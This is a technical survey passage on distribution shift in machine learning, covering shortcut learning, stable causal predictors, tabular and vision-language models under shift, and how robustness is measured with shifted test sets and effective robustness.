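No training method can protect a model against every change in $P(y\mid x)$. Take two possible targets, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, with the same distribution of inputs and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Whenever the correct answer is $Y$ under $Q_1$, it is $1-Y$ under $Q_2$. For any frozen model $f$,

$$\mathrm{err}_2(f)=\Pr[f(X)\ne 1-Y]=\Pr[f(X)=Y]=1-\mathrm{err}_1(f).$$

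The two error rates sum to one, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on $Q_1$ is 5% accurate on $Q_2$. No model can have a better worst-case accuracy than a coin toss, which gets 50% on both. Michel makes the same point in a footnote, noting that reversing the label probabilities leaves two tasks "directly at odds".

A weaker bound holds when the labels are opposite on only a share $s$ of inputs. A frozen model's error rates on the two targets then sum to at least $s$, because the errors on those inputs alone add up to $s$ across the two targets. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, any frozen model must have an error rate of at least 10% on one of the targets.

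Unlabelled inputs look the same in both targets, so they can't be used to tell which one the model faces. The limit therefore also applies to detecting harmful shift without labels, a problem that *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses for tabular models. A few labelled examples would distinguish the targets, as would a relevant fact in the input, such as who wrote the message. The limit doesn't apply to a model with labelled target examples in its context, because its full input then differs between the two targets. Without such information, the only option is to assume that one of the targets won't occur. The shape classifier relies on such an assumption, since it fails as badly as the colour classifier if the meaning of shape reverses.

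### A cow on a beach

Suppose that in the training photographs cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and the model then meets a cow on a beach. Anyone who sees the photograph will call the animal a cow, so $P(\text{label}\mid\text{image})$ has not changed. But sand used to indicate a camel and no longer does, so $P(\text{label}\mid\text{background})$ has changed. If the shape $s$ of the animal settles the label, then for a background $b$

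$$P(y\mid b)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,P(s\mid b).$$

The first factor in the sum stays fixed and the second changes. This is covariate shift for a model that uses the whole image correctly, but the rule has changed for a model that relies on the background. It is also a structural shift under the definition above, because the process that places animals in front of backgrounds has changed. The name of the shift depends on the variables, as it did for the hospital with older patients.

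The choice of variables also determines whether a good frozen model can exist. A photograph usually contains enough information to identify the animal, so one classifier can be right on both grass and sand. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that $P(y\mid x)$ seldom changes for images because people assign the labels by looking at the input. A medical table, in contrast, may leave out habits or living conditions that affect the risk of disease and differ between places.

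### Why training picks up shortcuts

In the example of shape and colour, a learner gains from using colour because shape is often wrong. That cannot explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds when the animal's shape is enough. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where a learner doesn't need the shortcut, because the reliable feature always determines the label and a straight boundary separates the classes. The shortcut takes just two values and is sometimes wrong. Models trained in the ordinary way still use it, for two reasons that can act separately.

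The geometric skew appears in a max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the shortest weight vector that still scores every training example on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed, on handwritten digits and small photographs, that fitting more images takes a longer weight vector. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases, but leave the cause open. A classifier that uses only shape has to fit all the images with shape weights. The total weight vector can be shorter if the background separates the majority, such as cows on grass and camels on sand, leaving short shape weights to fit the minority.

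Let $r$ be the length of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all the images. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

With $r=0.04$, for example, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the background changes the score by at least 1.2. This is enough to overturn a correct answer with a margin of 1. As the correlation between background and label disappears, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit approaches zero.

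The statistical skew arises because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps. At the start, every example changes the weights by about the same amount. If the background matches the label in a share $p$ of examples, the net change to the background's weight is proportional to $2p-1$, which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9 and zero when $p$ is one half. Later steps can undo this, but they become tiny once the model classifies its training examples confidently. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without a geometric skew, the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving that influence requires roughly squaring the training time, such as from a thousand steps to a million.

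One experiment tested the effect of statistical skew on neural networks by duplicating images. The control set contained two copies of each image, one with an added feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. To create the skew, the researchers repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies don't change which boundary has the widest margin, so any extra reliance on the feature had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the feature changed than those trained on the control set.

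The theorems apply to linear classifiers on these simple tasks, and the researchers expect other failure modes in real tasks. Some shortcuts are also hard to see. In another experiment, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a subtle difference between two colour channels.

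### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than a classifier of cows and camels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that these models still learn despite this variety. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a misleading feature, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one type of error, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is visible.

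For each case, the team generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower with the feature present. This left 124 shortcuts. The table gives the accuracy of some of the 15 models on the original questions, on the generated images with the shortcut, and on ordinary questions from the same tests.

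| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o was bound to score low on them because they come from its own errors, and this selection probably hurts models with similar training too. The study shows that such shortcuts exist, but not how common they are. Annotators confirmed fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors as shortcuts, but GPT-4o may have missed many other shortcuts when it screened the errors.

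Warning the models about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and a smaller Qwen model's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on generated images for some shortcuts raised its accuracy on unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%. This final test covered only about 25 shortcuts, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had learned to attend to the whole scene and that it normally relies on shortcuts for part of its performance. But the tempting answer was wrong in every generated image used for fine-tuning. The model may instead have learned to avoid the tempting answer, which would explain both the gain and the loss.

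Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, but the problem persists in other forms. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) collects 620 video clips in which the words suggest the opposite of the speaker's real attitude, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Every multimodal language model tested zero-shot scored far below chance. Reversing the answers of a model that read only the transcript gave 94.4% accuracy, so the words were misleading in nearly every clip, as intended. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models that match images with text and finds that the size and curation of the training data are among the more reliable predictors of robustness to shortcuts.

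### Stable predictors

A developer who knows in advance which relations are likely to change can leave them out of the model. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes how to do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow, or edge, from each cause to its effect. The mechanism of a variable is the process that generates it from its direct causes.

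One of their examples is a model trained on hospital patients to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because the hospital tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better. Doctors wanted to use the model to decide whom to admit. Patients have not received the extra care at that point, so relying on the model could have sent those with asthma home. The biology is the same in both settings, and only the admission policy has changed.

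In the graph, the edge from asthma to intensive care is unstable, meaning its strength or the mechanism it belongs to can vary between environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues call $P(y\mid z)$ stable if it is the same in every environment that shares the graph. They prove that it is stable if the mechanism that generates $y$ is stable and no path that carries statistical information from the inputs $z$ to $y$ contains an unstable edge. If the hospital had recorded who went to intensive care, a model that used that record along with asthma and pneumonia would have been stable against changes in admission policy.

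For the classifier of shapes and colours, the edge from the object's kind to its shape is stable, unlike the edge to its colour. A predictor that uses only shape is therefore stable as long as the frequencies of the two kinds stay fixed. Label shift would make it unstable, because it changes the mechanism of $y$ itself.

Choosing the right inputs is not always enough. In an example with chest X-rays, each hospital department has its own style of image, but nobody has recorded the department. Using either the X-ray findings or the style opens an unstable path, so the only stable prediction from ordinary conditioning is the overall rate of pneumonia. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that calculating what would happen if someone set the style from outside removes the unstable edge and keeps the useful information. A finer method, based on counterfactuals, can remove a single edge and leave the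 others. These calculations require knowledge of the graph, and the source data are not always sufficient for them.

In linear models with Gaussian noise, a stable predictor has the same squared error in every environment, but near the source it does worse than a predictor that uses the unstable relation. In one simulation, researchers drew the strength of that relation from a normal distribution centred on its source value of 5. The unstable predictor performed better on average when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst-case performance was poorer at every standard deviation they tried.

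The same pattern appeared in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals. One random forest, a collection of decision trees, used all the weather variables. Another used only humidity and wind speed, which a selection method had identified as stable. Each model was trained on one season and predicted the other three.

| Squared error | All variables | Stable variables |
|---|---|---|
| Same season (median) | 37 | 41 |
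| Other seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range) | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was more consistent but worse on average, even in new seasons. The selection method also used data from all four seasons, an advantage that a real zero-shot model would lack.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) finds that, across many real tabular datasets, causal methods perform no better on new domains than non-causal ones. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees stability only under assumptions that such datasets are unlikely to meet.

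### Changed relations in real tables

Liu and colleagues measured how often $P(y\mid x)$ changes in real tabular datasets, mainly American census data and traffic records. They used the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which splits a drop in performance between changes in $P(y\mid x)$ and changes in the inputs. The method compares the model's performance under source and target labels on inputs that are common in both datasets. It attributes any drop there to $P(y\mid x)$ and the rest to the inputs. The calculation needs target labels, so it can explain a failure but not predict one in the zero-shot setting.

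Accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target. In 87.2% of these pairs, the change in $P(y\mid x)$ accounted for over half of the drop. The table shows some examples, all for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in points | Share from $P(y\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
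| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the covariate shift in the last row by changing the mix of ages within California, and the method correctly attributed none of the drop to $P(y\mid x)$. In the Puerto Rico example, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The relation between inputs and answers changed most for college graduates in business and education, whose jobs and degrees implied different salaries in Puerto Rico and California.

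Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables are the main cause. The census table does not record the local cost of living or the state of the job market, both of which affect incomes. This may also explain the poor results of causal methods, because when an important variable is missing, there may be no subset of the recorded variables whose relation to the answer is stable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise notes that the source data may reveal little about the target.

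The 169 pairs come from only seven settings, so their proportions may not hold for tabular data in general. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and 45 methods in its 2025 revision. Changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

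### Tabular foundation models under shift

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural shift. The accuracy of a well-tuned tree-based model drops by anywhere from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools will answer their next question correctly. TableShift includes only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so it is of little use for estimating how often a shift is harmless.

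None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Across all tasks and methods, source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Some of this is arithmetic, because a classifier that does better on one class loses accuracy when the other becomes more common, as in the diagnostic test example. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that label shift is the underlying cause.

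Liu and colleagues found a much weaker link between source and target accuracy when $P(y\mid x)$ changed strongly. This is compatible with the TableShift result. TableShift pools tasks of very different difficulty, and a hard task tends to have low accuracy at both source and target. Liu and colleagues compared models within one pair of places at a time, so these large differences in difficulty could not strengthen the link.

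Loza and colleagues ran nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks. The models had only source rows as context, so the test was zero-shot. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The drops were largest for predicting raised lead levels in children's blood across levels of household poverty, and small for predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions, although two of the nine models needed too much memory to run on the voting task. Models that did better on source data usually did better on the target too, and no type of model was inherently robust.

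The third task is to predict whether borrowers will repay a home equity loan. Loza and colleagues classify the change as label shift, but pure label shift would leave the AUROC unchanged, and most of the models appeared to lose some. TableShift separates source from target by an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, so the borrowers themselves also differ. The drops in AUROC are uncertain because the source test set has only 278 borrowers, which gives each source AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03. The tree-based baseline lost 22.58 points of accuracy on this task. The foundation models' losses in AUROC were much smaller, which suggests that the shift harmed the cut-off more than the ranking, though the comparison is between different models.

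Loza and colleagues also report that models pretrained on real tables had higher AUROCs on the target than models pretrained on synthetic ones, but no smaller drops. This comparison is doubtful because they count Google's TabFM as pretrained on real data but describe its training tables as synthetic.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests the model TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Average accuracy was 79.6% within a state and 78.2% when the context came from a different state. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the figures were 66.8% and 64.2%, so most of that group's disadvantage existed before the shift.

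The process that generates the inputs can also change while the correct answers stay the same. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with six datasets on gut bacteria, where the task is to distinguish patients with conditions such as cirrhosis or type 2 diabetes from other people. Each row lists the relative abundances of hundreds of species, and most of the values are zero. A zero can mean that a species is absent or that the laboratory failed to detect it. The researchers kept the labelled context rows unchanged and altered the new samples by removing common species, adding zeros or replacing zeros with plausible values. They did not directly alter the species they had identified as most informative.

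Replacing zeros did the most harm. The foundation model TabDPT lost up to 32 points of AUROC, while the conventional tree-based methods random forest and XGBoost were considerably more robust. TabDPT matches a new sample to similar context rows, and Perciballi and colleagues attribute its losses to the difficulty of finding matches when the sample has far fewer zeros than those rows. Adding zeros improved TabDPT by up to 20 points on one dataset but made most of the other models worse. Even XGBoost, the most stable model overall, changed 15–25% of its predictions on two datasets when the researchers replaced zeros.

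Some of these losses may come from relevant changes. The researchers protected species in order of importance, and stopped when a random forest trained without the protected species lost more than about three points of AUROC. The species they then altered could therefore still carry much of the information about the disease.

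## How robustness is measured on shifted test sets

Measuring a frozen model's target risk requires labelled examples from the target. Researchers collect these in shifted test sets, which they use for scoring, not training. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which CLIP scored 76.2%, has several shifted versions. The accuracies below are for a smaller CLIP model and come from *CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the wording of CLIP's prompts.

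| Test set | Contents | Classes | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original photographs | 1,000 | 67.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs from a repeat of the original collection | 1,000 | 61.4% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and cartoons | 200 | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 200 | 49.4% |

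ImageNet-V2 was collected by closely following ImageNet's original process. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that small differences in such repeats still change accuracy substantially. A repeated collection shows how much a score depends on the details of one dataset, but not which details matter. CLIP did not use ImageNet's training examples and still lost about six points on ImageNet-V2, which suggests that the new photographs are harder.

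ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether a model recognises an object without its usual colours and textures. They cover only changes of style, and a high score may just mean that the training data contained many drawings.

A test set of selected hard cases, such as ImageNet-A, is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are. The scores also depend on the classifier used to select the photographs, because similar models tend to fail on the same ones. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) leaves ImageNet-A out of its comparisons because test sets filtered by a classifier behave differently from the others.

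ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with artificial damage, such as noise or fog. Every damaged picture has an intact original with the same label, so if a model's answer changes, the damage is the cause. But real cameras and weather may alter pictures in other ways, which may be why Taori and colleagues found such tests a weak guide to how models perform under natural shifts.

For WILDS, a suite of ten datasets, researchers left whole places or periods out of the training data and used them for testing. The satellite images date from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. The wildlife photographs for testing come from cameras in new locations, and the test slides of tissue in the Camelyon17 dataset come from a new hospital. This is the closest of these designs to real use, but many things change at once and a single score can't separate their effects. A large test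 set can also give false confidence. One Camelyon17 hospital supplies 146,722 image patches, which is enough to measure accuracy there precisely but can't show how accuracy varies between hospitals.

Test data from an unseen domain doesn't necessarily reverse the shortcuts, or misleading correlations, in the training data. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a test set for shortcuts, gives the example of the WILDS satellite images, where the test images were taken later but do not reverse the shortcuts. Two other well-known test sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain deliberate shortcuts but no unseen domain.

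### Rules for a zero-shot test

In a clean zero-shot test, researchers use target labels only to score the final predictions, not to choose the model, prompt, threshold or checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in its training).

Using target labels to choose the model with the highest test score inflates the reported score, even when all the models are equally accurate. Suppose 20 models each have a true target accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 1,000 examples. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 percentage points. If the models err independently, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.7 points above 70% on average.

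The problem is worse when the models really do differ in target accuracy. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. A researcher with target labels could pick the best model and report 95%, but a hospital without labels couldn't tell which model that was.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. They compared fourteen methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), this comparison showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent test procedures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing every method on several target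 domains instead of one.

The lists of classes have to match as well. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but the two scores are not comparable because it chooses from 200 classes on ImageNet-R and 1,000 on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues keep only the classes that appear in all the test sets in a comparison. When they test ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, they first map ImageNet's classes to those ten.

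An average should come with scores for each group. The standard score for the WILDS satellite images is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, so good results in one region can't make up for failures in another.

### Reporting what a method used

A method that changes no parameters and uses no labels can still draw on a good deal of information. For example, CARPRT, a method by Dong and colleagues, starts with a set of unlabelled images and 247 templates, which are phrases such as "a photo of a" that go around a class name. It scores every image against every class name in every template. For each template, it provisionally assigns each image to the class with the highest score. The template's weight for a class depends on the average score of the images assigned to that class, so a template about aerial views can count for more with "airport" than with "apple". To classify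 an image, CARPRT adds up the weighted scores for each class.

To test the method under distribution shift, the team set the weights once, on unlabelled ImageNet test images, and applied them unchanged to the four shifted versions in the table above. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.6 points higher than with equal weights. A full description of this test would include the following:

| Information | Use in the test |
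|---|---|
| Model parameters | Fixed |
| Target class names | Known |
| Target images | Not used for the weights |
| Source images | Unlabelled ImageNet test images, used for the weights |
| Templates | A pool that other researchers built from templates for 16 datasets, including ImageNet and variants of it |
| Temperature (how unequal the weights can be) | 1.5 for ImageNet and its variants |
| Target labels | Used to calculate accuracy |

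Some of the templates may describe the shift in advance, which could raise the method's score. Equal weighting used the same templates, so its score could rise too, and this advantage would not explain the method's gain over it.

The temperature raises a different problem, because it may have been chosen using test labels. Dong and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their tests on ten specialised datasets, such as flowers and aircraft, and marked this value as selected in a table of test accuracies, which require labels. Average accuracy was 67.3% at 1.0 and between 66.6% and 67.0% at the other values they tried. These differences are small compared with the gain over equal weights, which was about 3.4 points, so the result doesn't depend on the temperature. Readers can only judge this because the paper gives the other values.

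The paper also has results for the same shifted sets using weights from each set's own unlabelled images, which appears to be the method's usual setting. These accuracies were 0.2 to 0.4 points lower, so access to target images seems not to have helped. Dong and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet weights are more stable because ImageNet has more images.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues prefer, requires an estimate of the target accuracy to expect from a model's source accuracy. Miller and colleagues studied how closely the two accuracies are related. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and scored each one on a source test set and a shifted one. They plotted one accuracy against the other after applying the probit transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal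 distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b.$$

The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source | Target | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeated collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
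| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| WILDS wildlife, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| WILDS wildlife, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. The line usually lay below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models lost accuracy on the target, but by a predictable amount. General bounds on target error, such as the one by Ben-David and colleagues, would allow much more scatter around the line.

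The high $R^2$ values partly reflect the wide range of models. Some of the CIFAR-10 models were trained on only 1% of the training data, and including such weak models makes a trend look tighter. Two strong models can still differ by an amount that matters in practice.

A simple Gaussian model, similar to one that Miller and colleagues propose, shows how a line can arise. Suppose two equally common classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same noise covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ answers according to the sign of $w^\top x$. Its accuracy is

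$$\mathrm{acc}_P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

If the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation of the noise by $\gamma$ in every direction, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P).$$

Every linear classifier lies on the same line. But if the noise grows only in some directions, classifiers that depend on those directions lose more accuracy than others, so two classifiers with the same source accuracy can have different target accuracies. Miller and colleagues use this kind of change in covariance to explain why the trend is weak when they add random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images.

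### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Shi and colleagues write the definition with the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has much the same effect as the probit. A set of baseline models determines the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$ of the line. For a source accuracy $x$, the predicted target accuracy is

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

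where expit is the inverse of the logit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big).$$

On an illustrative line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6, a source accuracy of 76% has a logit of 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.553, which corresponds to a predicted target accuracy of 63.5%. The table compares a model that exceeds this prediction with a weaker model.

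| | Source accuracy | Predicted on target | Actual on target | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 76% | 63.5% | 70% | +6.5 points |
| Weaker model | 65% | 50.5% | 60% | +9.5 points |

The weaker model has greater effective robustness but still scores ten points lower on the target, so the stronger model is the better choice there.

The plain drop in accuracy is also a poor measure of robustness because it depends on source accuracy, even among models on this line, which all have an effective robustness of zero. With a slope of 1, the shift multiplies each model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. A model with 50% source accuracy falls to 35.4%, a drop of 14.6 points, while one with 95% falls to 91.2%, a drop of 3.8 points.

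The result also depends on the baseline models. In the WILDS wildlife data, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch, so the same model can look robust compared with one baseline and ordinary compared with the other. When the models have different training data, the result also depends on which source test set is used.

### When the line disappears or reverses

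The line is an empirical regularity that fails on some shifts. On Camelyon17, target accuracies still varied widely after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but did not remove it. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and Miller and colleagues suspect that similarity among images from the same slide or hospital also contributes to the variation.

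When a shortcut reverses at the target, the line relating source and target accuracy can slope downward, so that classifiers with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. In a variant of the earlier example with shape and colour, a classifier adds up a shape signal, which alone gives 75% accuracy, and a colour signal, which alone gives 90%. The two signals have independent Gaussian noise, and the colour signal reverses at the target. A classifier that uses only shape scores 75% at both the source and the target. One that gives colour a little over half the weight of shape scores 89% at the source and 48% at the target. The classifier with the highest source accuracy scores 93% there but only 21% at the target.

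*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition for tests of this kind. The misleading correlation has to reverse at the target or become weak enough compared with the noise. Source and target accuracy then have no strong positive correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that a test set where the two accuracies are strongly positively correlated does not test for reliance on harmful shortcuts. They found this correlation in most of the leading test sets they examined. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change misleading correlations.

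Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, describes a dangerous shortcut. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it would fail on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. If most patients with collapsed lungs at a second hospital also have tubes, the model will do well in a test there despite this flaw.

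Despite this argument, test sets with the line can still be useful. For example, a hospital whose patients resemble those in the test set can use the score to choose a model. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a test set is a good test for shortcuts, because random pixel noise weakens the line too, without reversing any obvious shortcut.

A test set can also follow the line overall even though models with higher source accuracy tend to do worse on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which target examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to select a subset of examples with this pattern, and checked the correlation on models not used in the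 selection. The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
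| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 on the subset. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared when the models used to select the subset and those used to check it came from different families of networks.

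A correlation shows how consistent a trend is, but not how large. Suppose that as source accuracy rises by ten points, accuracy falls by three points on 77% of the target examples and rises by 30 points on the rest. Accuracy on the whole target set then rises by about 4.6 points, even though better models do worse on most of the examples, because the loss on those examples is small.

The cause of the reversals is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to shortcuts, and the chest X-ray subset does differ from the full set in patients' sex and race, in how often medical devices appear and in one group of lung conditions. But if the target hospital labelled certain findings differently from the source hospitals, models that had learned the source labels well would also do worse on those examples. The comparison with the most frequent errors doesn't rule this out.

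The researchers also tested vision-language models zero-shot on five of the selected subsets. The correlations with source accuracy stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because these models had not trained specifically on the source data. The source and shifted data may both be new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

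### Disagreement between shifted tests

A model that does well on one shifted test may do badly on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this in natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on the source dataset, as a clean test requires. The table shows results for the largest models after training on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

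| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so testing on only one of these sets would determine which model looks better. Their source scores differ by only two points and don't predict either gap.

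Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether gains on one shifted test go with gains on another once source accuracy is taken into account. At each checkpoint $t$ of a training run, they predicted the score on shifted test $d$ from the source score and calculated the residual

$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}\big(s_t^{\mathrm{source}}\big).$$

This is effective robustness again, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of many different models. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals:

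$$\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big).$$

Some of these correlations between tests were positive and others negative, whereas most would be positive if robustness were a single general property. The sign for the same pair of tests could differ between models, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models.

Noise may account for part of this. OPT stayed near 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so its residuals there may be mostly random. The study also covers only one task and looks at changes during training, so two tests could still agree more closely when used to rank finished models. The large differences in the table do not depend on the partial correlations.

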